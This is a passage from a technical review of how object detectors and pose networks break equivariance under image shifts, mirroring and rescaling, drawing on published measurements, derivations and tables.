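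The measure is too lenient in another respect, because AP50 hardly changes when boxes are slightly displaced. A detector could place every large box one pixel short of the image's shift and still have an AP50 gap close to zero.

Shifting all images by the same amount and comparing AP before and after would reveal even less. COCO's objects already lie at all sampling phases, so a one-pixel shift only changes which objects lie at which phase. About as many objects move to a better position as to a worse one, so AP barely changes even though individual detections appear and disappear.

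*Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* also reports gaps between a best and a worst score, but its 33 crops per image cover a full cycle of sampling phases. A one-pixel test such as Manfredi and Wang's covers only a small part of that cycle.

### Counting boxes instead of scoring datasets

In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) directly counted equivariance violations in Mask R-CNN, which requires no labels. They resized COCO images to 800 by 800 pixels, cut two random 736 by 736 windows from each, and ran the detector on both. For each box in the region the windows share, they looked for the best match in the other window, using each match at most once. A box counts as consistent if its IoU with its match exceeds 0.9.

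| Version of Mask R-CNN | Consistent boxes | Box AP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.1% | 40.1 |
| Fixed blur filters before downsampling | 68.8% | 40.9 |
| Blur filters that adapt to the image | 69.8% | 41.4 |

For the standard detector, 35% of boxes have no close counterpart in the other window. This looks much worse than an AP50 gap of five to eight points, mostly because the test is stricter, especially for COCO's many small objects. The windows can also be up to 64 pixels apart in each direction, so their content differs near the edges, and an object cut off in one window may be whole in the other. Some of the unmatched boxes are due to these harmless differences.

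The comparison between the detectors in the table is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because all the detectors were tested in the same way. Fixed blur filters reduced the share of inconsistent boxes from 34.9% to 31.2%, about a tenth. Manfredi and Wang found a larger reduction from blurring, 30%, but most of the inconsistency remained in both experiments.

In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023) cut windows of 128 by 128 pixels around objects in COCO photographs and moved each window by up to 64 pixels in each direction. They drew a map for each object, with one point per shift, and coloured each point by the IoU between the labelled box and the detector's most confident box. An equivariant detector would produce a map of a single colour.

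Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of Faster R-CNN. The one trained only on centred objects did well in a small area around the centre. The other was trained on objects at random positions across the whole range, and its average map was nearly uniform, but individual maps still had dark patches where it did poorly. For one patch, they compared a shift inside it with a shift just outside. At both shifts, the detector proposed three boxes, one of which had an IoU of about 0.7 with the labelled box. Only the order of their scores differed, so a different box ranked first.

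Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to draw such maps without labels. They map the boxes from all shifts back to the original position, average their corners, and compare each prediction with this "consensus" box. If the left edge of a car is predicted at 400, 402, 400 and 401, the consensus is 400.75. In their example, the map looks almost the same as the one based on the label. But if the detector selects one object at half of the shifts and its neighbour at the other half, the average box lies between the two and fits neither.

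Small shifts like these are common in ordinary video. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) reports inconsistent detections from Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on frames that look alike. In its opening example, Mask R-CNN finds three out of four people in each of two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart. Both frames would get the same score for the share of people found, even though the detections disagree. Consecutive frames also differ in noise, lighting and pose, so the inconsistency can't all be due to position.

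### Detectors since 2020

No one appears to have published a table like Manfredi and Wang's for the detectors of 2025 and 2026, including YOLO11, YOLO26, RT-DETR, the DINO family, and open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects the user describes in words. The forum experiment with YOLOv8, RT-DETR and YOLO26 shifted whole images, but it doesn't show how much the scores oscillate or how many objects are missed as a result.

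The closest published test of current detectors moves one object and leaves the scene where it is. Zlotnikov and colleagues cut an object out, filled the hole with invented background and pasted the object elsewhere in the same photograph. They did this in 1,355 images with YOLO26, RF-DETR, D-FINE, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN. On average the detectors kept 94% of their AP50 for the moved objects, with a range from 89% to 102%, and returned 9.3% fewer boxes. (Their table also has missed objects falling by 16.4%, but the range beside it runs from −0.2% to +40.7%. The minus sign must be a misprint, and a rise of 16.4% would agree with their text.)

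Of the changes that did harm, moving the object did the least, far less than rotating or shrinking it. The 6% loss doesn't measure equivariance, because the object's surroundings changed along with its position, and even an equivariant detector can respond differently to a car on the pavement than to a car on the road. The editing may also have left traces.

### Shift tests on pose networks

The nearest recent evidence on whole-image shifts, from 2025, concerns networks that locate a person's joints. Wang, Lin and colleagues, in *Shift Equivariant Pose Network*, shifted the input by one pixel in both directions and measured how far the predicted joints were from where they should have moved. Like CenterNet, the networks they tested produce a coarse map with a peak at each predicted location, here with one cell for every four pixels. These are their results on COCO:

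| Network | Equivariance error | AP | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBaseline, a standard network | 1.073 | 68.0 | 90.6 |
| Network with blur filters | 1.014 | 68.2 | 90.6 |
| Network with a more exact reading of the peak | 0.639 | 68.7 | 90.6 |
| Wang and colleagues' redesigned network | 0.033 | 69.2 | 90.6 |

For joints, AP uses a similarity based on distances between points instead of IoU. Wang and colleagues describe the error as a mean squared error, but their formula uses an unsquared distance, so the values are best used to compare the networks. ViTPose-B, a strong transformer network, had an error of 1.267. Averaging its predictions with those for the mirrored image reduced the error to 0.927.

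The table is also the clearest evidence that accuracy scores don't reflect the problem. The error fell by 97% from the first row to the last, while AP50 didn't change.

Blurring helped very little here, and much of the remaining error comes from how coordinates are read from the standard network's map. The method takes the highest cell and moves a quarter of a cell towards the higher neighbour. A quarter of a cell is one pixel, so with cells at 40 and 44, the only possible coordinates are 39, 41, 43 and 45. When the image moves by one pixel, the predicted joint therefore moves by zero or two pixels, an error of one pixel even if the map is perfect. After a two-pixel shift, the same rule can give exactly the right answer. Wang and colleagues' measurements for shifts of up to eight pixels show this zigzag, with the error dropping at even shifts, so testing only even shifts would underestimate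 the error.

On MPII, a second dataset of people, they tested the two fixes separately and together. The standard network's error was 1.686. Fixing only how the peak is read reduced it to 1.082, fixing only how the network handles shifts reduced it to 1.140, and fixing both reduced it to 0.113. Each fix alone therefore removed about a third of the error, while the two together removed 93%. When several parts of a detector each break equivariance, fixing one can appear to do almost nothing because the others still break it. This matters for interpreting Manfredi and Wang's ablations, which changed one component at a time.

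Wang and colleagues also cropped the image around each person using boxes from a detector, YOLOX, instead of hand-drawn ones. This lowered the share of correctly located joints by 3.6 percentage points with the more exact reading alone, and by 2.7 points with the redesigned network. The redesigned network is less sensitive to displaced boxes, but most of the loss remains, presumably because YOLOX also misses people and gets the size of its boxes wrong.

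### Shifts of less than a pixel

Nearly all of these experiments shift images by whole pixels, although objects in front of a camera don't move that way. The recent measurements of shifts by fractions of a pixel are on image classifiers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) moves images in steps of a sixth of a pixel and also tests whole-pixel shifts by cropping. Of the three public transformers added for comparison, the plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under cropping but did better than the other two under fractional shifts.

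A ranking of detectors from whole-pixel tests may therefore not hold for real motion. However, the fractional test also blurs the image slightly, because it computes the in-between values by interpolation. A half-pixel shift replaces each pixel with the average of two neighbours, whereas a one-pixel shift leaves every value intact. Some of the change in ranking could come from how the networks respond to the blur.

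## Mirrored images: causes and size of the violations

Convolution guarantees that a detector handles some shifts correctly away from the image borders, but not mirroring. The network has to learn from examples that a car facing left and its mirror image facing right need mirrored boxes.

### Why filters need mirrored partners

Take a row of pixels with a bright object in the middle:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0

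The filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts each cell's left neighbour from its right neighbour, which gives 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which marks the object's left edge. The row is its own mirror image, so mirroring it changes nothing and the filter marks the left edge again. An equivariant layer would have to produce the mirrored map, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

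The general rule follows from the same kind of algebra as for shifts. Let M mirror an image on an infinite grid, so that (M I)(u) = I(−u), and let ψ̃ be the mirrored filter, ψ̃(w) = ψ(−w). Then

((M I) ⋆ ψ)(u) = Σ_v I(−v) ψ(v − u) = Σ_v I(v) ψ(−v − u)

= Σ_v I(v) ψ̃(v + u) = (I ⋆ ψ̃)(−u) = (M (I ⋆ ψ̃))(u)

Filtering a mirrored image with ψ gives the same result as filtering the original with the mirrored filter ψ̃ and then mirroring the output. Filtering and mirroring therefore commute for every image only if ψ = ψ̃. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) proposes symmetric filters for image classifiers. A network with these filters that averages its last feature map over all positions gives a photograph and its mirror image exactly the same class probabilities.

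Symmetric filters alone don't make a detector's boxes equivariant to mirroring. If every filter in the network is symmetric, including those in the head, the mirrored cell outputs the same horizontal displacement as the original cell, but mirroring must reverse the sign of that displacement. In the earlier example, where the car needs +4 and its mirror image −4, this network would output +4 both times and put the mirrored box 8 pixels too far right.

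A detector therefore needs filters in mirrored pairs. If the layer above also contains (1, 0, −1), that filter marks the object's right edge, and mirroring the image mirrors both maps and swaps them. The head can compute the displacement from the difference between the maps, which changes sign when they swap. Filters in later layers must also be paired, so that the weights one filter applies to one map are the mirror image of the weights its partner applies to the other. Ordinary networks don't enforce this pairing.

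### What training on mirrored copies achieves

Most training procedures mirror a random half of the images, along with their labels. This rewards equivariance only indirectly, because the training loss compares each prediction with its label, not with the prediction for the mirrored version of the same image.

Suppose the left edge of a car is at pixel 400. One network predicts 402 on the photograph and 398 on its mirror image, after mapping back to the original coordinates. Another predicts 402 both times. Both are two pixels off on each image, so they have the same loss, but the first violates the mirroring relation by four pixels and the second satisfies it. The two predictions are guaranteed to agree only if the errors shrink to zero, and even then only on the training images.

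The training data don't force the network to learn filters in mirrored pairs either. Leaving aside the sampling grid, if we mirror every filter of a trained network and reverse the sign of the horizontal displacements it predicts, the new network does as well as the old one on the mirrored and unmirrored images together. Every good solution therefore has a mirrored counterpart that is equally good, but training finds only one of the two, and that one can be asymmetric.

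### The hidden shift in a mirror test

Even perfectly paired filters fail the test if downsampling keeps different columns in the two images. If the columns of an image are numbered from 0 to W − 1, a layer with a stride of 2 centres its filter on columns 0, 2, 4 and so on. Column i of the mirrored image is column W − 1 − i of the original, so on the mirrored image the layer centres it on the original columns W − 1, W − 3, W − 5 and so on.

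| Width | Columns used in the image | Original columns used in the mirrored image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 6, 4, 2, 0 |

If W is even, W − 1 is odd, and the two sets have no column in common. If W is odd, W − 1 is even, and the layer uses the same columns in reverse order.

The mismatch amounts to a one-pixel shift. With five such layers and an input 640 pixels wide, the coarsest map has cells at columns 0, 32, 64, up to 608. On the mirrored image, these cells fall on the original columns 639, 607, 575, down to 31, each one pixel to the left of a multiple of 32. The mirror test therefore also shifts the image by one pixel relative to the grid. Manfredi and Wang found that a one-pixel shift is enough to disrupt detections, so some of the violations in a mirror test are really translation violations.

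An input width of 641 pixels removes the hidden shift at all five layers. If the detection program only accepts widths that are multiples of 32, a tester can move the mirrored copy one pixel to the right instead. The grid then falls on original columns that are multiples of 32 again, and only the border differs.

Whether the width must be odd depends on the filter. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, derive the condition (i − k) mod s = 0 for an input of size i, a filter of size k and a stride of s. For a stride of 2, this is equivalent to the even-padding condition. Pooling in 2×2 blocks therefore needs an even width. Max-pooling is equivariant to mirroring Zhang's row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, although not to shifting it by one pixel. The row pools to 0, 1, 0, 1, and its mirror image pools to the reverse, 1, 0, 1, 0.

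The same fault affects rotation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, work out which pixels a stride-2 layer uses on a map of even size before and after a 90-degree turn. Counting from 1, it uses odd rows before the turn and even rows after it. They built a detector, MessDet, whose filters come in eight rotated versions, and added a layer before each downsampling step that shrinks the map from 2n to 2n − 1 cells. They also added these layers to RTMDet, an ordinary convolutional detector, and compared AP averaged over classes on two collections of aerial images:

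| Detector and dataset | Even sizes | Odd sizes |
|---|---|---|
| MessDet, DOTA-v1.0 | 78.15 | 78.51 |
| MessDet, DOTA-v1.5 | 71.26 | 72.42 |
| RTMDet, DOTA-v1.0 | 77.34 | 77.10 |

Aligning the grid did not improve RTMDet. Its filters are not rotated copies of each other, so alignment could not make it equivariant. MessDet's gains are small and may come partly from its larger size, since the added layers increase it from 16.2 to 19.0 million parameters.

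Wu and colleagues also tracked the even-sized MessDet's equivariance error during training, which included random rotations and flips. The error fell but stayed above that of the odd-sized version. In image classification, Edixhoven and colleagues found that approximately equivariant networks can become less equivariant as they train. Training can therefore reduce or increase the error when the architecture doesn't guarantee exact equivariance.

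### Mirror error and true error

The standard measure of these violations comes from research on locating body joints and facial points. Yang and Patras (2015), in *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, run a model on an image and on its mirror image, map the second set of points back, and average the distances between corresponding points:

e_m = (1/K) Σ_k ‖q_k − p_k‖

Here K is the number of points, q_k is the prediction for point k on the original, and p_k is the mapped-back prediction. Mapping back also swaps left and right labels, since a left wrist looks like a right wrist in the mirror. Dividing by the size of the person or face makes the errors comparable across images.

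They tested two models of human pose, both trained on mirrored copies as well as originals. These predate the use of deep networks for the task. Average accuracy, measured as the percentage of joints located correctly, hardly changed:

| Model and test set | Originals | Mirror images |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of parts, Buffy | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Mixture of parts, Parse | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| Mixture of parts, Leeds Sports | 55.6 | 56.0 |
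| Latent tree, Leeds Sports | 61.6 | 61.4 |

Mirroring changed individual predictions a great deal but barely changed average accuracy, as also happens with shifts. On the 1,000 Leeds Sports images, the mirror error for wrists was about 18% of body size for the mixture of parts and 20% for the latent tree, or 36 to 40 pixels for a person 200 pixels tall. The share of wrists located correctly differed by less than half a percentage point between the original and mirrored images.

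Images with a large mirror error also tended to have a large true error, which is the distance between the predicted and hand-labelled points. The correlation was about 0.6 on the two smaller pose datasets and 0.7 on Leeds Sports. For four face models tested on 689 photographs, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.74.

This makes mirror error useful for testing without labels. Part of the connection is a mathematical certainty. If g is the true position of a point, the triangle inequality gives

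‖q − p‖ ≤ ‖q − g‖ + ‖p − g‖

so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong by at least half the distance between them. If a detector puts the left edge of a car at 400 in the photograph and at 412 after mapping back, one of these values is at least six pixels off. The correlation adds that the prediction on the original image is often wrong as well, presumably because difficult images cause errors in both versions.

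Agreement between the original and mirrored predictions proves much less than disagreement, since a detector can make the same mistake on both images. A correlation of 0.7 means that mirror error accounts for only about half of the variation in true error. These figures are for points, so we can't infer from them how strong the correlation is for a modern detector's boxes.

Yang and Patras used mirror error to find difficult photographs. For each face model, they compared the 150 images that had the largest mirror error with the 150 that had the largest true error. They report a high overlap between the two sets, whereas a random choice would have matched 22%. They also report a high overlap between the images chosen with one model and those that were difficult for another.

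### Measurements on detectors

Henderson and Izquierdo (2018), in *Reflection Invariance*, give an early example with bounding boxes. They submitted portraits of Alan Turing and Prince Charles, along with their mirror images, to Microsoft's How-Old.net, which finds a face and estimates the person's age. In the mirrored portraits, the face box was smaller, by five pixels in width and height for Turing and by one pixel for Charles, and the age estimates for both men were lower. Two photographs are too few to show how common such violations are.

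They also found asymmetry in code that should have none. A Gaussian blur filter is symmetric, so blurring and then mirroring an image should give exactly the same result as mirroring and then blurring it. With 32-bit arithmetic, the blur function in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, broke this symmetry on many test images, but with 64-bit arithmetic it preserved it on all of them. The differences arise because mirroring reverses the order in which the computer adds the numbers, which changes the rounding. They are far too small to move a box by five pixels directly, but they can change which candidate box NMS keeps.

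A much larger effect appears in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, whose researchers mirrored every frame of a set of street videos in the hope of making detections steadier. The opposite happened:

| Detector | Change in consistency (percentage points) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | −5.3 | −19.3 |
| Mask R-CNN | −5.4 | −19.4 |
| RetinaNet | −7.3 | −25.5 |
| SSD | −10.1 | −28.4 |

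Consistency here is the share of objects that the detector either finds in both of two consecutive frames or misses in both. It compares one mirrored frame with the next, not a frame with its own mirror image. The accuracy figures are more relevant but hard to believe, because mirroring changed average accuracy by less than one point for Yang and Patras's pose models and was among the relations that failed least often in Spieker and Gotlieb's test. Mirroring also keeps every pixel, although the article suggests that it degrades the structure of the image. A mistake in mirroring the labels could also lower the measured accuracy. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on these numbers.

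Nobody appears to have published mirror errors for the boxes of YOLO26, RT-DETR or similar current detectors on COCO or on road images. The closest recent count comes from a much easier task, finding foreheads in photographs of faces. In *Forehead ROI Localization under Real-World Imaging Degradations via Cross-View Pseudo-Labeling*, Sharma, Jaswal and colleagues (2026) trained Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, for this task and ran it on 15,000 photographs and their mirror images. In 107 cases (0.7%), the two boxes had an IoU below 0.75 once the mirrored image's box was mapped back.

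That rate is probably close to the best case. Each image has one large, roughly symmetric target, and the threshold is loose enough that a box 70 pixels wide can move 10 pixels sideways and still pass. In 90 photographs, the detector found a forehead in only one of the two versions. If the 107 include these 90, only 17 had two boxes that disagreed.

All 107 images that the mirror check rejected also had an average confidence below 0.80, the minimum that Sharma and colleagues required, so the confidence check would have rejected them too. This fits the idea that disagreement signals a mistake, but the mirror check added nothing to the confidence check on this task.

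### Choosing images to label

Several research groups use the disagreement between a detector's predictions on an image and on its mirror image to choose which images people should label next, which is called active learning. They test whether this disagreement is useful for choosing images, but do not measure how large it is.

*Consistency-based Active Learning for Object Detection* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2021) compares the predictions on an image with those on four altered copies, one of them mirrored. Each pair of boxes gets a value between 0 and 2, the sum of their IoU and a confidence-weighted measure of how well their class scores agree. The best images to label were those with a pair near 1.3, rather than those with the lowest values. Very low values often come from stray boxes. In one example, a low-confidence "tv" is paired with a low-confidence "car", although the detector finds the dog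 in the picture reliably. With Faster R-CNN, the full method, which also balances the classes, beat random selection by an average of 2.9 points of AP50 on one dataset and 0.8 points of AP on COCO. The score averages over all four alterations, so mirroring accounts for only part of these gains.

Elezi, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Labels Are Equal*, use only mirroring. They match boxes by IoU and rank images by how much the class probabilities differ, ignoring differences in box position. Choosing images by this disagreement helped most with classes the detector handled badly, such as bottles and potted plants, but it worked only if they had also trained the detector to give consistent predictions on mirrored images. Without that training, it gave an AP50 of 63.3 after the first round of labelling, compared with 64.2 for random choice, and it was clearly better only in the fifth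 round, at 70.3 compared with 69.3.

This doesn't contradict Yang and Patras, because a detector may learn little from an image on which it errs. Elezi and colleagues argue that disagreement that remains after consistency training indicates what the detector cannot learn without labels. In an ordinary detector, some of the disagreement may come from unpaired filters and the hidden one-pixel shift, and labelling more images removes neither.

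## Rescaled images: causes and size of the violations

A detector can satisfy the rescaling relation only approximately, and only over a limited range of object sizes, because no finite set of filters handles every change of size exactly and shrinking an image destroys detail. In contrast, convolution handles some shifts exactly away from the image borders, and mirrored pairs of filters can do the same for mirroring.

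### Why a filter of fixed size breaks the relation

Let S resize an image by a factor s, so that (S I)(u) = I(u/s). To leave pixels aside for a moment, treat a row of the image as continuous, which turns the sum in the convolution into an integral. Substituting v = s·w gives

((S I) ⋆ ψ)(u) = ∫ I(v/s) ψ(v − u) dv = ∫ I(w) · s·ψ(s·w − u) dw

= (I ⋆ ψ_s)(u/s) = (S (I ⋆ ψ_s))(u), where ψ_s(w) = s·ψ(s·w)

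For s = 0.5, the filter ψ_s is twice as wide as ψ and half as high. Filtering a half-size image with ψ therefore gives the same result as filtering the original with ψ_s and then shrinking the output. Filtering and resizing commute for every image only if ψ = ψ_s. This is impossible unless the filter covers only a single point, because the two filters otherwise have different widths.

The filter (−1, 1, 1, −1) responds most strongly to a bright bar two pixels wide. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, its highest output is 2, in the middle of the bar. If the bar is four pixels wide, the output is 0 in the middle and peaks at 1 on either side, so the next layer receives two weak signals instead of one strong one.

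A layer can hold mirrored pairs of filters, and it could also hold copies of each filter in several sizes. Two copies are enough for mirroring because mirroring an image twice restores it, but repeated halving never does. Kumar, Brazil and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason scale equivariance is harder to build than rotation equivariance in *DEVIANT*, a study of 3D detection for driving.

The alternative is for the detector to learn each size from examples, but object sizes vary widely. In *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, Singh and Davis (2017) measured the sizes of objects in COCO relative to the image. The smallest tenth of objects had relative sizes of at most 0.024, and the largest tenth had relative sizes of at least 0.472. The second limit is almost 20 times the first.

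### What shrinking removes

Suppose a bright pole one pixel wide stands in column 10 of one image and in column 11 of another. Halving the images by averaging merges these two columns into one, so the half-size copies are identical and the detector must return the same box for both. That box, scaled back to full size, cannot fit both poles. So even a perfect detector violates the relation by at least half a pixel on one of the two images. Half a pixel hardly matters for a car 80 pixels wide, but it is 8% of the width of a six-pixel object.

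The strict definition of equivariance in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requires every transformation to have an inverse. Shrinking a pixel image has no inverse because it discards detail. Enlarging is a cleaner test because it keeps the detail, so missing detail can't explain a detector's failure on an enlarged image.

### Anchor sizes and pyramid levels

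Older detectors handled size with an image pyramid, a set of resized copies of each image. An object that shrinks to half its size looks the same as before in a copy twice as large, so the detector finds it in that copy instead. This works well but takes a lot of computing time. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, replaced the copies with feature maps that the backbone computes anyway, at strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. They enlarge the coarser maps, add them to the finer ones, and apply the same prediction head to every level.

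If an object shrinks to half its size, it covers as many cells on the next finer level as it did on its original level. But the features on the finer level come from different layers with different weights, so the detector isn't guaranteed to make the same prediction.

Objects whose sizes fall between two anchor sizes cause a further problem. Lin and colleagues use anchors with areas of 32², 64², 128², 256² and 512² pixels, one size per level. A square object 64 pixels wide can match its anchor perfectly. One that is 45 pixels wide has an IoU of at most 0.51 with the 32-pixel anchor and 0.49 with the 64-pixel anchor, both below the 0.7 threshold for a positive label. A fallback rule then selects the anchor with the highest IoU. At 46 pixels, the 64-pixel anchor has the higher IoU, so the object is assigned to the other level. Hosoya and colleagues found that some momentary misses in video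 happen at such switches between anchor sizes.

In the second stage of a two-stage detector, an explicit rule decides which level supplies the features for a proposed region of width w and height h:

level = floor(4 + log₂(√(w·h) / 224))

The number 224 is the usual image size for training classifiers. The rule divides regions as follows:

| √(w·h) at the network's input | Level | Stride |
|---|---|---|
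| Below 112 pixels | 2 | 4 |
| 112 to 224 pixels | 3 | 8 |
| 224 to 448 pixels | 4 | 16 |
| 448 pixels or more | 5 | 32 |

For a square region 230 pixels wide, the level formula gives 4.04, which rounds down to level 4. At 95% of that size, the region is 218.5 pixels wide and the formula gives 3.96, which rounds down to level 3. The second stage then applies the same head weights to a different map with a grid twice as fine, on which the region spans 27 cells instead of 14.

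Size changes of 5% are routine in traffic. A car whose distance from the camera grows from 38 to 40 metres appears 5% smaller in the image. Such a car can cross the threshold from one frame to the next, and it can cross back if the size of its proposals varies by a few pixels around 224.

Nobody appears to have measured how far boxes jump at these thresholds. There is some reason to expect small jumps in most cases, because Lin and colleagues got similar accuracy with separate heads for each level, which they take as a sign that the levels carry similar information. *Feedback RoI Features Improve Aerial Object Detection* (2023) removes the threshold by dropping the rounding and blending the levels with weights that change smoothly with the region's size.

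Standard versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with a feature pyramid use the rounding rule. FCOS, a single-pass detector without anchor boxes, gives each level a fixed range of object sizes during training. Recent YOLO models are trained with task-aligned assignment, which has no size thresholds and picks the cells whose current predictions fit the object best, so the network largely learns which level handles which size. Transformer detectors such as RT-DETR can combine features from several levels in each prediction.

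Learned assignment still depends on size. Nayeem, Taranum and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Stride-4 Prediction Level Help a Pretrained YOLOv10*, explain that task-aligned assignment in its strict form only considers cells whose centres lie inside the object's box. At an input size of 640 pixels, 16.6% of the training boxes in VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, contain no such centre on the usual three grids. On a grid with a stride of 8, a box 12 pixels wide and high always contains one. At half that size, it contains one at only 9/16 of all positions. (The Ultralytics software softens the rule by enlarging very small boxes for this purpose.)

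### The preprocessing trap

The sizes in these rules are in pixels at the network's input. As *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) describes, preprocessing turns the source image into an array of fixed size, so resizing only the file tests very little. If a network has a 640-pixel input, a car 80 pixels wide in a 1280 by 1280 file is 40 pixels wide at the input, and it is still 40 pixels wide there after a tester halves the file's width and height.

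To change an object's size at the network's input, the tester has to resize the photograph and paste it onto a canvas of constant size. On a 1280-pixel canvas, the half-size car is 20 pixels wide when it reaches the network. A canvas larger than either version is best, because both versions then have an artificial border.

The canvas must stay constant because networks can also respond to the share of the image that an object fills. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) tested this with DINOv3-L, a transformer that computes general-purpose image features, by pasting the same object, pixel for pixel, onto grey canvases between 256 and 1536 pixels wide. The similarity between the object's features on different canvases, where 1 means identical, fell to 0.77 at the largest difference in canvas size. The experiment concerned image retrieval, so it did not measure the effect on bounding boxes.

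Preprocessing also changes which objects count as small. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports that resizing drone recordings to 640 by 640 pixels consistently moved objects into smaller size categories. Results broken down by object size should therefore use each object's size at the network's input.

### The resizing filter and the hidden shift

The result of a rescaling test depends on both the detector and the method used to resize the image. The crudest way to halve an image is to keep every second pixel, which causes aliasing before the image reaches the network. It also shifts the picture by a quarter of a pixel in the half-size copy. The centre of column 2i lies at 2i + 0.5, so it should land at i + 0.25, but the column becomes column i, whose centre is at i + 0.5. Averaging neighbouring pixels avoids both errors.

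Differences between sensible resizing methods seem to matter little for accuracy. In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) resized images under one convention and later recomputed the affected results with the slightly different rules of the Ultralytics software. No accuracy figure in the main part of their paper changed by more than 0.04 points. However, accuracy over a dataset could hide small displacements of individual boxes.

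Even ideal resizing moves objects relative to the prediction grid. At 95% size, the left edge of the car from the earlier examples moves from 400 to 380, and its sampling phase on a stride-32 grid changes from 16 to 28. Some failures in a rescaling test are therefore translation failures. A tester can estimate their share by pasting each resized copy at several positions a pixel apart. If the boxes vary as much between positions as between sizes, the change of size is probably not the cause.

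Azulay and Weiss found that image classifiers are sensitive to tiny rescalings as well as to one-pixel shifts. They shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and then enlarged it by one pixel, a change that a person cannot see. With photographs of about this size, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the predicted class around 30% of the time in modern networks, compared with around 10% when the photograph nearly filled the canvas. They attribute the difference to the training photographs, which mostly showed objects at close range. The effect also appeared with different resizing algorithms.

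### Accuracy at different sizes

Singh and Davis made an early attempt to measure how a mismatch between training and test sizes affects accuracy. They reduced ImageNet photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels, enlarged them back to 224, and classified them with a network trained on sharp images. Accuracy fell more at smaller intermediate sizes.

Their results for detectors are less dramatic. They tested every version on images enlarged to 1400 by 2000 pixels and computed AP for small objects only:

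| Training | AP, small objects |
|---|---|
| Images at 1400 pixels, small objects only | 16.4 |
| Images at several sizes | 19.5 |
| Images at 800 pixels | 19.6 |
| Images at 1400 pixels | 19.9 |
| Several sizes, ignoring objects that appear too large or too small | 21.4 |

Training at the test resolution gained only 0.3 points over training at 800 pixels. Singh and Davis attribute the small gain to large objects, which become too big to learn from at 1400 pixels. Their SNIP version, in the last row, uses each object only in the copies where it is neither very large nor very small. This works around the limited range of sizes the network can handle but does not extend it.

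More recent work shows how strongly detectors still depend on size at the input. Nayeem and colleagues trained the smallest YOLOv10 model on VisDrone at several input sizes, with and without an extra prediction grid at a stride of 4:

| Input size in pixels | AP, usual grids | AP, with extra grid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.09 | 15.77 | +1.68 |
| 896 | 18.16 | 18.74 | +0.58 |
| 1280 | 22.45 | 22.32 | −0.13 |

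Doubling the input size raised AP by more than eight points, while the finer grid helped only at small input sizes. This suggests that coarse grids explain a modest part of the trouble with small objects. The finer grid's gain shrank between 640 and 896 pixels partly because the training settings changed. With the original settings, a single run at 896 pixels gained 1.31 points. The results at 1280 pixels also come from single runs.

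Becker and colleagues asked whether sliced inference, which cuts a large image into overlapping tiles and enlarges each one, helps in any way other than by making objects larger. On VisDrone, a YOLO26m model reached an AP of 37.41 at 1280 pixels. Adding tiles and merging their boxes in the usual way gave 37.89, while training at 2048 pixels without tiles gave 41.25. Recall followed the same curve against object size in input pixels at every resolution, and the detectors found almost nothing below about 6 pixels.

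That limit gives a tester a rough lower bound for the rescaling relation, at least for aerial images. Missing pixels explain only part of the failures above it. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, recall fell by only 0.03. Recall was 0.09 lower for originally small objects than for these degraded objects at the same apparent size, often because other objects hid or crowded the small ones.

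In most of these experiments the researchers retrained the detector for each input size, so the results show what a detector can learn at that size, not how a fixed detector responds to a resized image. Becker and colleagues came closer to testing a fixed detector in two experiments. They ran a YOLOv10s model trained at 2560 pixels on images enlarged to 3072, and its AP changed only from 39.51 to 39.64. They also ran models trained at 2048 pixels on much larger aerial images at full size. The AP50 of these models was 4.1 to 5.9 points lower than that of a method that combined a reduced view with detailed tiles, and the gap was largest for objects over 256 pixels. Fixed detectors thus seem to tolerate moderate enlargement but fail on objects far larger than those they were trained on.

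*PP-OCRv6* (2026) introduces a family of text-reading systems and tests their text detectors on 600 images resized by seven factors from 0.35 to 2.83. Scores are the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The medium model averaged 86.67% over the seven sizes. At the largest size, all the new models stayed above 81%, while two models of the previous generation scored 67.28% and 65.81%. Enlarging an image removes no detail, so lost pixels cannot explain the older models' low scores. The comparison also shows that detectors can be made considerably more tolerant of size changes, although the figures come from the developers' own tests of their products.

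### Lost objects and wrongly sized boxes

These figures measure accuracy, not agreement with the relation. A detector might find ten cars in a photograph and seven in the half-size copy, with each of the seven boxes exactly half as large. It has lost accuracy and violates the condition that both lists contain the same objects, but the boxes it kept are equivariant. Another detector might find all ten cars in both images but draw every box 10% too wide in the copy. Its AP50 would stay the same, although every box would violate the relation.

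The available evidence suggests that rescaling mostly causes detectors to miss objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank single objects, the five detectors usually stopped reporting them instead of replacing the correct detection with a wrong one. Nobody appears to have published how well a current detector's remaining boxes agree with the original ones after a whole scene is resized.

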